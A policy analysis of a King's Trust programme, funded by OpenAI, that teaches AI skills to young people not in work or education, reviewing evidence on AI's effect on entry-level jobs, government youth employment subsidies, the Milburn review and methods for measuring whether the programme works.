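Milburn thought it "premature to treat AI as a major cause" of the current number of NEET young people. The NEET rate has rarely fallen much below 10% in 25 years, and ChatGPT has existed for only four of those years. But he noted early signs that vacancies were falling faster in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the United States. For their 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of workers. In the first version, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The economists accounted for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as a lost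 contract, but could not fully rule out a change that particularly affected junior programmers, such as the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring spree.

Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found a similar pattern in Britain in *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, also from 2025. He used job adverts and online career profiles to compare firms whose staff did more exposed work with other firms, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Relative to the other firms, the more exposed firms cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%. The drop in junior jobs is only slightly larger than the overall drop, so his results are as much evidence that exposed firms shrank as that young people lost out.

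Other researchers have found much smaller effects. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. The first version of the paper, published in 2025, found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Those results are mainly about people who already had jobs, whose pay might not change if their firm kept them but stopped hiring school leavers. The data also end in 2024, when AI tools were far weaker than they are now.

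Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked at hiring directly in March 2026, using a large American household survey. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI. However, 22- to 25-year-olds had become about 14% less likely to start a job in these occupations, though this estimate was only just statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in how people read these results.

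AI has probably made it harder for young people to get into some office and programming jobs, but the size of the effect is uncertain and little of the evidence is British. Finance, legal and creative firms told a London taskforce that higher payroll taxes were making them hesitant about entry-level hiring and that AI was a tempting alternative, according to the Institute for the Future of Work, which supports the taskforce. These comments do not show how many posts the firms have cut.

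Most of these studies cover people in their early twenties in jobs that often require a degree. A trainee who left school without GCSEs is more likely to be affected indirectly, by competing for a shop job with a graduate who can't find office work.

AI lessons fit most naturally into training for administrative support, data entry and routine customer service, but Milburn lists all three among the entry-level roles most exposed to automation. This leaves the Trust with a difficult choice, because a course that prepares people for work at a hotel, a builders' merchant or a care provider might contain less AI but lead to a job that lasts longer.

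### Getting past automated screening

Someone applying to stack shelves may now have to complete an online form, pass an automated CV check, take a psychometric test and record video answers to questions. Milburn's interim report describes these steps as increasingly common, even for jobs that need few or no qualifications. They favour applicants who are confident, have a quiet room and know what recruiters expect. An applicant with anxiety and a cracked phone may have had a better chance when she could meet a manager in person.

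Software can also be unfair in ways applicants never see. Farooq Mughal and Aneesa Zafar, of the University of Bath, cite a review of research on algorithmic recruitment that found a risk of discrimination. For example, a system that learns from a firm's past hires may mark down people with gaps in their CVs because the firm rarely hired such people. Human recruiters discriminate too, and some may be worse than the software, so the main worry is that one flawed system could reject the same person at dozens of employers.

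The Trust can help with part of this. Trainees could practise recorded interviews until the format no longer frightens them, and use a chatbot to check which of the advert's requirements their CV leaves out. Tutors should also teach them to ask for adjustments, because employers have a legal duty to make reasonable ones for disabled applicants, which might mean a phone call instead of a video.

Coaching applicants to get through initial screening has limits. If a chatbot helps every applicant write a polished letter, employers learn less from letters and may add another test. A guaranteed interview would help a trainee more, because she would skip the screening.

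### The objection that training cannot create jobs

The strongest published argument against relying on training is *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis* (Mughal and Zafar, 2026). They were responding to the government's plans for technical education from the age of 14, and did not discuss the Trust. They argue that young people have long been told to get the right skills and make themselves employable, but that technical education "cannot create labour demand". They point to falling vacancies and to graduates working below their level of qualification, and conclude that employers' decisions matter as much as applicants' skills.

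Milburn's account of past policy supports them. For more than 20 years, governments have focused on preparing young people for work through skills, job search and benefit rules. None of this brought the NEET rate close to the best-performing countries' rate of about one in 20.

Training can affect who gets a job, even if it can't affect how many there are. An AI course would be useful if it helped a young woman who has never worked to get a shop job ahead of someone who would have found another within a week. But the person who misses out may be just as badly off as she is. For *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested whether helping some jobseekers in France harmed others. Across 235 areas, they randomly varied the share of unemployed young graduates who were offered help with finding work. The people offered help were more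 likely to have a stable job eight months later, but the advantage faded. It also came partly at the expense of jobseekers who had not been offered help, especially where jobs were scarce. This is a concern for the Trust because jobs are scarce in much of Britain now.

Training might also fill vacancies that would otherwise stay open. Milburn found about 1.5 vacancies for every unemployed young person not in education, and youth unemployment has risen more than expected from the fall in vacancies. Both facts suggest that young people and employers are failing to find each other, which a good course could help with. But the ratio overstates young people's chances, because unemployed people of all ages and people changing jobs apply for the same vacancies. Some vacancies also have requirements that an AI lesson wouldn't help with, such as a care job that requires a driving licence.

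Mughal and Zafar are right about the national problem, but their argument is a weaker objection to a programme this small. Even the 1,250 additional jobs in the more hopeful earlier illustration would be few beside the 690,000 vacancies open at any one time, so national demand would not limit the programme. But a shortage of local jobs easily could, for example if 12 people finished a course in a seaside town in October and all applied to the two shops that were hiring. The Trust should therefore check who is recruiting before it decides where and when to run a course.

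### What has worked before

In *Do Youth Employment Programs Improve Labor Market Outcomes?* (2019), Jochen Kluve and colleagues reviewed 113 evaluations of youth employment programmes from around the world. Only just over a third of the results showed a significant improvement in employment or earnings. In rich countries, the kind of programme mattered less than how well its staff chose and delivered the services. Programmes were more likely to succeed if they combined several kinds of help, or if they assessed each person's needs and followed up.

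The benefits can also take years to appear. *What Works?*, a 2018 review by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, combined more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people of all ages. Average effects were close to zero in the first year and larger after two or three years, particularly for training. The gains were also larger for the long-term unemployed, which is a good reason for the Trust to recruit them.

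Training for jobs in one industry has some of the best results. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, a 2022 paper by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviews four American trials that assigned places at random, so applicants who got a place should have been similar at the start to those who didn't. The training raised earnings by roughly a tenth to a third, mainly by getting people into better-paid industries. Staff designed the courses around jobs that local employers needed to fill. They also taught workplace behaviour, helped with problems such as childcare, and screened applicants before admitting them.

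One of the four trials was of Year Up, a programme for Americans aged 18 to 24 that offers six months of training and then a six-month internship. Researchers chose at random which of 2,544 applicants would be offered a place. About a year and a half after applying, those who got an offer were earning 53% more per quarter than the others. Year Up cost about $28,000 per person, and the employers who took interns paid 59% of that.

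These results do not transfer easily to the Trust. Year Up's students had finished high school and passed a selection process, requirements that would have excluded many of the people the Trust wants to reach. The programme also lasted a year, so its results are not good evidence for a half-day AI workshop, even though both teach technology to young people.

From 2009 to 2011, Britain's Future Jobs Fund paid employers to give unemployed young people six-month jobs of at least 25 hours a week. Officials at the Department for Work and Pensions compared participants with similar young people who had not taken part. Two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in a job without a subsidy, a large difference for people who had been struggling to find work. The comparison was not randomised, so some of that difference may come from who signed up.

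### Placements, employers and coaching

These studies suggest that the Trust should choose a job first and then design the lessons around it. For example, a hotel group might agree to March interviews for everyone who completes the course and tell the course team how its receptionists use AI. The team could then teach the booking system and phone manner as well as how to check drafts.

Some employers' promises commit them to much more than others. A firm can "support" a course by lending its logo. A guaranteed interview takes about an hour of a manager's time, and a reserved vacancy is a bigger commitment because the firm has to hold the post open. The Trust should ask each employer for a number of interviews or jobs, in a named place by a named date, and publish how many it delivered. If few employers sign, the Trust will learn that demand may be weak before it recruits a full class.

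A placement gives a trainee a reference and work experience to discuss in interviews, which a certificate can't. It should last long enough for a supervisor to trust her with some of the work. In two days she may only watch, but in four weeks she could handle real complaints and be able to tell an interviewer about one that went wrong.

Coaching should continue after the last lesson, because a missed bus or a harsh word from a manager can end a job in its first weeks. The Trust already follows up with its Get Into trainees. A half-hour call every month for six months takes three hours of staff time, which costs £75 at the £25 an hour assumed earlier, nearly twice OpenAI's contribution per place. The Trust could save money by calling weekly in the first month and then only when someone asks.

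### The subsidies already available

The government already subsidises jobs for some of the young people the Trust supports, so the Trust does not have to fund work experience by itself. FE News reported that the government expects its £2.5 billion Youth Guarantee to provide up to 500,000 opportunities, including 295,000 in training and work experience. Three of the offers to employers are particularly relevant.

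| Offer | Who qualifies | What the employer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs Guarantee | People aged 18 to 24 who have been on Universal Credit and looking for work for 18 months (12 months from April 2027) | Wages for up to 25 hours a week for six months |
| Youth Jobs Grant | Young people out of work for at least six months | £3,000 |
| Apprenticeship bonus | Young apprentices at small and medium-sized businesses | £2,000, on top of the £3,000 if both apply |

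The Jobs Guarantee was due to open across Great Britain at the end of November 2026, after trials in six areas. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *90,000 young people furthest from work to be given guaranteed job* (2026), more than 400 employers have backed it, including Lidl and Boots. Only "hundreds" of people had started jobs through it by mid-November, so it is still far from its goal of 90,000 by March 2029. The two bonuses, which ministers set out in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, require less from both the government and the employer than the guarantee does.

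The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that the Jobs Guarantee cuts the cost of employing a 21-year-old on the minimum wage for six months by around 86%, while the Youth Jobs Grant cuts it by around 30%, according to the Intergenerational Foundation's *A generational challenge* (2026). A 30% cut might persuade an undecided manager to hire, but probably not one who has no work to offer.

A subsidy paid to an employer who would have hired the person anyway adds cost without adding a job. In *Targeted subsidies, rather than wasteful tax breaks, are needed*, Lindsay Judge, research director of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, estimated that the Jobs Guarantee costs £38,000 for each additional job. At that price, OpenAI's £1 million would pay for about 26 additional jobs.

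A cheap AI course therefore has a surprisingly low standard to meet. Counting only OpenAI's money, the Trust would match the Jobs Guarantee if about one trainee in 950 got a job because of the course. If total spending came to £200 a place, it would need about one in 190. A fair comparison would also consider how long the jobs lasted and how hard it was for people to find work beforehand, and the Jobs Guarantee may well do better on both. The low standard is still the best argument for trying the course, despite weak evidence that short courses lead to work.

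### Milburn's final report

In his final report, Milburn calls for every NEET young person to have a legal right to a route into work, education or training (Elton, 2026, *Milburn Review*). A new local Youth Opportunity Service would arrange that route, along with help such as counselling.

Milburn's proposals for first jobs are mostly aimed at employers. Gopal (2026), in *The Milburn report and youth unemployment*, lists £3,000 for each young person an employer recruits and a cut in employer National Insurance that would begin with retail and hospitality. Milburn also urged caution about raising the minimum wage for 18- to 20-year-olds to the adult rate. The Resolution Foundation, in *Take a chance on me* (2026), similarly favoured a pause in those increases, but estimated that recent ones had been worth over £379 million in a year to the 230,000 young people on youth rates.

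The tax cut is more doubtful. Judge estimated that scrapping employer National Insurance for all under-25s would cost £132,000 per additional job, because employers would also save money on the under-25s they already employ. Milburn's cut would start with two sectors, so Judge's figure does not apply directly, but the cut could waste money in the same way on a smaller scale.

Milburn recommended a new pre-apprenticeship programme, larger apprenticeship incentives for employers, and higher contributions from employers who train older apprentices, according to Camden (2026), in *Milburn sets out apprenticeship shake-up to favour young people*. He would also let young apprentices finish without passing Level 2 English and maths. This change could help many of the Trust's trainees more than an AI certificate would.

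Milburn estimated that his guarantees, with £5.8 billion of investment, could bring 440,000 people into sustained work by 2036. That investment comes to about £13,200 per person. Reports differ on his target for the NEET rate, which Camden gives as 5% by 2036 and Gopal as 6.8%.

Much of the argument since has been about benefits. Milburn would end some health and disability payments for many under-25s, which would save £3.6 billion a year by 2036/37. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, which campaigns against poverty, welcomed the plan for more support but warned that the cuts could undermine it, since people need bus fare to get to college. The New Economics Foundation, a think tank, wanted the government to create jobs through local economic planning, which is close to Mughal and Zafar's view.

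### The government's response

On the day the report came out, Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told Parliament that the government accepted Milburn's first two recommendations. *Work and Pensions Secretary statement on the Milburn review* (McFadden, 2026) describes them as a legally backed Opportunity and Support Guarantee and a more personal, locally run service. Each eligible young person would have one place to go, one trusted adviser and one plan. McFadden also said that people who can take up the help should be expected to do so.

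Acceptance in principle leaves much undecided. In *The independent Young People and Work Review* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions promises new local youth services "starting from next year", a White Paper setting out the full plans in 2027, and legislation after that. The partnership ends in about May 2028, so the legal guarantee may not exist until most of the trainees have finished. Tutors should tell trainees who have seen the headlines that benefits stay the same while the government considers the report.

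### Where an AI course could fit

The Jobs Guarantee offers the best opportunity. It includes support before and during the job, and at 25 hours a week it leaves time to study. A trainee could take the Trust's AI unit while working at a supermarket, then practise on the supermarket's own tools with a supervisor nearby. Six months' wages at £12 an hour come to about £7,800, which is 195 times what OpenAI is giving per place. The Trust would be adding a small amount of teaching to a placement that someone else had paid for.

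Many trainees would not qualify for the scheme, which is for people on Universal Credit who are looking for work. That leaves out most NEET young people. From April 2027, people who receive the health element of Universal Credit will be able to volunteer for it. The scheme does not cover Northern Ireland or anyone over 24, so the Trust would have to find its own employers for trainees in either group.

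The new local services could refer people to the Trust, and Milburn's pre-apprenticeship programme, if ministers adopt it, could include an AI unit. But the government's guarantee can be met with "training" as well as with a job, so an adviser with a full caseload might book someone onto a three-hour AI workshop and record the guarantee as met. The Trust could refuse to let its shortest courses count towards the guarantee unless the young person already has a placement, an interview or a longer course to go on to.

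## Measuring whether the programme worked

The Trust can count how many young people reach each of several stages, from first hearing about the course to holding a job a year later. The later counts are harder to collect but give better evidence of whether the programme worked. The table shows how the counts could differ for a hypothetical programme that enrols 10,000 people.

| What the Trust counts | Invented number | What the number leaves open |
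|---|---|---|
| People reached | 60,000 | Whether they did more than open a web page |
| People enrolled | 10,000 | Whether they came back after the first lesson |
| People who finish | 6,000 | Whether they learned anything |
| People who pass a skills test | 4,500 | Whether employers value the skill |
| People in work after six months | 2,800 | Whether the job lasts |
| People in work after twelve months | 3,100 | Whether they would have found work anyway |
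| Additional jobs | 100 | Whether someone else missed out |

All seven numbers could be correct at once. The last is so small because 3,000 of the 3,100 people in work after a year would have been working even without the course.

Reach figures are the easiest to inflate, even if a charity words them carefully. In *Experience AI*, the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing education charity, expects to reach over 45,000 educators by the end of 2026 "who can reach an estimated 4.4 million young people". That assumes about 98 young people per educator. A headline that shortened this to "4.4 million reached" would include pupils whose teachers never used the lessons.

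Employment figures depend on when they are collected. Someone who finishes a course in June reaches the six-month mark in December, when many shops employ temporary Christmas staff. A second check at twelve months would show whether a job recorded in December had ended in January.

The partners' published target is to "support" up to 25,000 people, which is at best a count of people enrolled. OpenAI also wants the programme to build practical skills and confidence, but its published aim includes no pass rate. Lake mentions no target for completion or jobs and no evaluation plan, though the partners may have an unpublished one.

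### Where "three in four" comes from

The King's Trust says on its events website that three in four of the young people it supported over the last five years moved into work, education or training. It gave Parliament's Education Committee the same figure in March 2025, in *Written Evidence by The King's Trust (FES0070)*, without explaining how it was calculated.

The charity's annual reports explain part of it. The Trust surveys people who have taken its programmes and counts how many have a "positive outcome". The Prince's Trust Group's *Annual report 2018/19* defines this as moving into education, employment, training or volunteering three months after completing a programme. These are the UK results for two older years and the two most recent ones:

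| Year | Any positive outcome | In a job or self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 78% | 49% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 47% |
| 2024/25 | 71% | 39% |
| 2025/26 | 70% | 38% |

The Prince's Trust's *Group Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024) gives a result of 77% for that year. "Three in four" therefore looks like a rounded average of several years' surveys, though how the Trust combined them is unclear. The two latest results are below the Trust's 2021 to 2025 goal of a positive outcome for at least three-quarters of the people it helped.

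The statement also covers everyone the Trust supported, while The King's Trust Group's latest UK survey result covers only people who completed employment or enterprise programmes. In 2024/25, 49,277 of the 67,368 people the Trust supported were on education programmes, according to its *Group Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). Most people on those programmes were school pupils, who were already in education and would normally still be there three months later.

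The 70% with a positive outcome includes people who were volunteering, though the statement mentions only work, education and training. In 2025/26, 38% of the UK sample were in work, 27% were in education or training and 10% were volunteering, with some people in more than one group. Without those who were only volunteering, the 70% would fall to between 60% and 65%.

The King's Trust Group's impact reports give sample sizes but no UK response rate. The samples were 2,038 people in 2024/25 and 1,624 the year after. The 2024/25 sample equals about 12% of the people on employability and enterprise programmes that year. This is not a response rate, because the Trust may not have contacted everyone and some people had not finished their course.

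Samples of this size would be large enough if the people who answered were typical of everyone who finished the course. But suppose 100 people finish a course and 40 answer the survey, and 28 of those 40 (70%) are working or studying. If only 24 of the other 60 are, the true figure is 52%. The survey figure could also be too low, because someone working night shifts may be too busy to reply.

The Group's latest report also does not give the time at which the Trust now follows people up in the UK, though it specifies three months for the international programmes. Three months would be too soon to tell whether a job had lasted.

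### Why the figure needs a comparison group

Even if every trainee answered the survey, the Trust would know what they were doing but not what the course had changed. About 65% of people who have been NEET for less than a year return to work or education anyway, so a course that recruited only from this group could report that rate without having helped anyone. The 65% is not a fair benchmark for the Trust's 70%, though, because the two figures cover different people and different follow-up times.

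Comparing one year with another doesn't show whether the programme worked. The share of the Trust's trainees in work fell by 11 percentage points between 2017/18 and 2025/26. Its courses may have become worse, but there are also fewer entry-level jobs, and the Trust has changed its mix of programmes. A rise to 45% in 2028 would not prove that AI lessons had worked, because the job market or the mix of programmes could have changed again.

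The Trust's evidence to Parliament includes a limited but useful comparison from Power Up, a pilot that gives apprentices mentoring and help with workplace skills. At week nine, 93% of the pilot's apprentices were still on a partner's apprenticeship scheme, compared with the usual 47% at week four. The gap is striking, especially since the pilot's apprentices had five more weeks to leave. But the partner may have chosen more committed apprentices for the pilot, or treated them better because people were watching.

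At least one outside study set out to compare the Trust's support with other help for young people. *Long-term Evaluation of Self-employment Assistance Provided by the Prince's Trust* (Meager, Bates and Cowling, 2001) covers 2,000 people in England aged 18 to 30 who had started businesses with the Trust's support. The study included four surveys over three years, but the 2001 report covers only the first, which was too early to show long-term effects. The sample also left out anyone who gave up at the planning stage, because it included only people who had already started a business.

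No comparison-group study of the Trust's current employability courses had been found by early December 2026, though one may exist. The Trust could use any of three designs for such a study of the AI programme.

### Drawing lots for places

If 200 eligible people apply for 100 places in Leeds, the Trust could offer the places to 100 of them at random. A year later, it would compare how many people in that group were in work with how many were among the 100 who missed out. Since chance alone decided who got a place, the two groups should be similar on average in health, qualifications and motivation, which is hard to measure from an application form.

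The Trust has to turn away 100 people in Leeds however it allocates places, so some people who need help may miss out with or without a lottery. Offering places to whoever applies first would favour confident people with good internet access. Nobody yet knows whether the course helps, and those who miss out could still use a jobcentre or take another course. The Trust could also give places to people in urgent need before the draw and leave them out of the study.

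A bigger difficulty is that a lottery needs more applicants than places, and the Trust may struggle to fill 25,000. Lotteries for a few popular courses might be enough, although their results might not apply to a town where staff had to search for every trainee.

The Trust could instead give everyone a place and draw lots for extra help. For example, all trainees could attend a workshop, and half could then have three months of coaching. This design would be easier to defend to a youth worker who had referred someone. It would show whether the coaching was worth its cost, but not whether the workshop itself helped.

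Some people who miss out will take a free AI course elsewhere, which would narrow the gap between the groups. The study would still be useful, because it would test whether the Trust's course does more than the help already available. But if trainees took jobs that people in the comparison group would otherwise have got, the study would overstate the benefit to the town as a whole.

### Starting in some towns first

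The Trust could open the course in a randomly chosen half of its locations in April 2027 and in the rest nine months later. Young people in the later locations would be the comparison group until their own courses began.

The Trust probably can't train tutors and find rooms everywhere at once, so some towns will have to wait however the order is chosen. A 19-year-old in one of those towns could still reasonably complain about waiting because of where she lives. Choosing the order at random avoids starting with the towns where managers expect the best results.

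The practical problems are more serious. If a new warehouse hired young people in one of the early towns, the course could appear to have helped them find work. The Trust had 13 centres in 2024/25, too few for such local events to average out reliably. The Trust could add colleges and other partners that deliver its programmes, but they would all have to keep to the timetable.

People in the same town also share a job market, so 100 trainees from one town provide less information than 100 spread across the country. If differences between towns accounted for just 1% of the variation in who finds work, a study with 100 people per town would need about twice as many people as a simple lottery.

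The nine-month wait is also short. If the early courses ended in June 2027, the Trust could compare job results in December, before the later towns started in January. A comparison at twelve months wouldn't be fair, because many people in the later towns would have taken the course by then. Making the later towns wait a full year would delay their start until April 2028, about a month before the partnership ends.

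### Matching trainees to government records

The Trust could also compare its trainees with similar people in government records. Analysts at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already do this for other organisations through its Employment Data Lab service. An organisation sends in details of its participants, and the analysts look for similar people who did not take part. Generation UK, a training charity that used the service, explains in *From Data to Impact* that the analysts can track benefit claims and use income tax records to track employment.

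DWP's *Employment Data Lab analysis* of Spear, a programme from the charity Resurgo, followed 954 people aged 18 to 27 in and around London for two years. Its main measures were the average number of weeks in employment after two years and the share who were NEET after one. Counting weeks is a good way to avoid the Christmas problem, because a two-week job adds only two weeks to the total.

Two other DWP studies include practices worth copying. DWP's *Employment Data Lab Analysis* of DurhamWorks, a county council programme, used three headline measures chosen before the analysis began, so the analysts could not pick whichever results looked best. The assessment of DWP's *Job Finding Support programme* tracked people for a year from referral. Starting at referral rather than at the first lesson means the study includes people who never turned up.

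Matching avoids turning anyone away, but the Trust would have to share details that identify trainees, and some may not want their names passed to the department that pays their benefits. The service gives organisations results only for groups, which should reassure some trainees. The Trust should also explain the study at enrolment and let trainees refuse without losing their place.

The main scientific weakness of matching is that records do not measure motivation. Two 20-year-olds may have the same qualifications and benefit history, but only one asked about a course. She might have found work sooner than the other even without it. Matching is also difficult for people who have never had a job, because they have little history to match. DWP's *Employment Data Lab* acknowledges that a sample may be too small, or a suitable comparison group too hard to find. In those cases, the analysts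 describe what happened to participants without estimating the programme's effect.

Gaps in the data could be a particular problem for a UK-wide programme. DWP analysts left Scottish participants out of their main study of another programme, Street League, because of limited data. Northern Ireland runs its own benefits system, so trainees there may also be hard to include. Scotland and Northern Ireland accounted for a third of the young people the Trust supported in the UK in 2024/25.

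Results also arrive late. Generation UK reports that organisations typically send information about people who took part two to three years earlier. DWP's *Employment Data Lab Interim Analysis* of a Nottingham programme could not estimate the programme's effect on education because recent education data were not yet available.

Allocating places on the most popular courses by lottery, and using matching for the rest, looks like the best combination. The Trust could use government records to follow both the lottery applicants who won a place and those who didn't, so the result would not depend on who answers a survey.

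### How many people a study needs

Even with a good design, chance makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose 30% of young people would be in work a year later without the course. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- **n** is the number of people in each group.
- **p₁** is the share in work without the course, here 0.30.
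- **p₂** is the share in work with the course.
- **1.96** sets the significance level at 5%. If the course had no effect, about one study in 20 would still appear to find one.
- **0.842** sets the power at 80%. If the effect were real and of the assumed size, about four studies in five would detect it.
- **p₁(1 − p₁)** and **p₂(1 − p₂)** measure how much results vary between people within each group.
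- **p₂ − p₁** is the effect the researchers want to detect.

If the course raised the share in work to 33%, the two terms for variation would be 0.21 and 0.2211, totalling 0.4311. Dividing by 0.03² gives 479, and multiplying by 2.802², or about 7.85, gives 3,760 people in each group. The Trust could fill the group taking the course with 15% of its planned places, provided it could also follow 3,760 people who did not get a place.

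| Share in work with the course | Additional jobs per 100 people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5 | About 1,370 |
| 33% | 3 | 3,760 |
| 32% | 2 | About 8,400 |
| 31% | 1 | About 33,000 |

Detecting a rise to 31% would require more people in the trained group than the programme has places. The formula for sample size divides by the square of the difference, so detecting an effect one-third as large requires roughly nine times as many people.

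Government records could provide a larger comparison group. Comparing all 25,000 trainees with about 50,000 similar people could, in theory, just about detect a one-point rise. But imperfect matching could easily create a false difference of the same size, and adding more people would not remove it.

People who don't turn up make the programme's effect harder to detect. If half of those offered a place never attended, a three-point benefit for those who did would average 1.5 points across everyone offered a place. Detecting that would take about 14,900 people in each group. The researchers could not just exclude the no-shows, because the people who attended would probably be more motivated than the comparison group.

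At £200 a place, the course would match the Jobs Guarantee on cost if it led to one additional job per 190 trainees. Detecting so small an effect would take about 120,000 people in each group, so a study that found no statistically significant effect would not prove that the course had failed. The Trust should publish the range of effects that fit the data. For example, if a study with 3,760 people in each group measured a gain of one percentage point, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of one point to a gain of three.

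The Trust could use a much smaller study to test whether the lessons improved skills, because good teaching should affect test scores more than employment. If 40% of untrained people and 60% of trained people could find the false refund promise in the letter to Ms Harris, about 95 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The lessons' effect on jobs might still be uncertain.

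### What to look for in a 2028 report

In 2028, readers will learn very little from the headline number alone. The table lists what a useful report would contain and what should make them suspicious.

| Look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Trainees' status before the first lesson, with unemployed, inactive and non-NEET people listed separately | Website visits, downloads or video views counted as people trained |
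| Numbers who enrolled and finished, by length of course | A completion rate that leaves out people who quit in the first fortnight |
| Results on unfamiliar tasks, with the pass mark | Only satisfaction scores or trainees' ratings of their own confidence |
| Work at six and twelve months, set against a comparison group | A "positive outcome" rate with no response rate or follow-up date |
| The full cost, including money from other funders | OpenAI's £1 million divided by everyone the programme reached |
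| An independent author with access to the data and freedom to publish | Success stories chosen by the Trust or OpenAI |

An independent author should also publish the main measures before seeing any results, just as the DurhamWorks analysts chose theirs in advance. Success stories can show how a course helped someone, but with 25,000 trainees, the partners could find a dozen moving ones even if the programme had no effect on employment overall.

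Even a report in December 2028 would be incomplete, because it could give twelve-month results only for people who finished by about the end of 2027. Someone who finishes in May 2028 won't reach the twelve-month mark until May 2029. Results from government records would probably come even later. To get them, the Trust should ask trainees for permission and identifying details when they enrol, because many will have changed their phone numbers by 2029. It would also have to hold any lottery before the first lesson.
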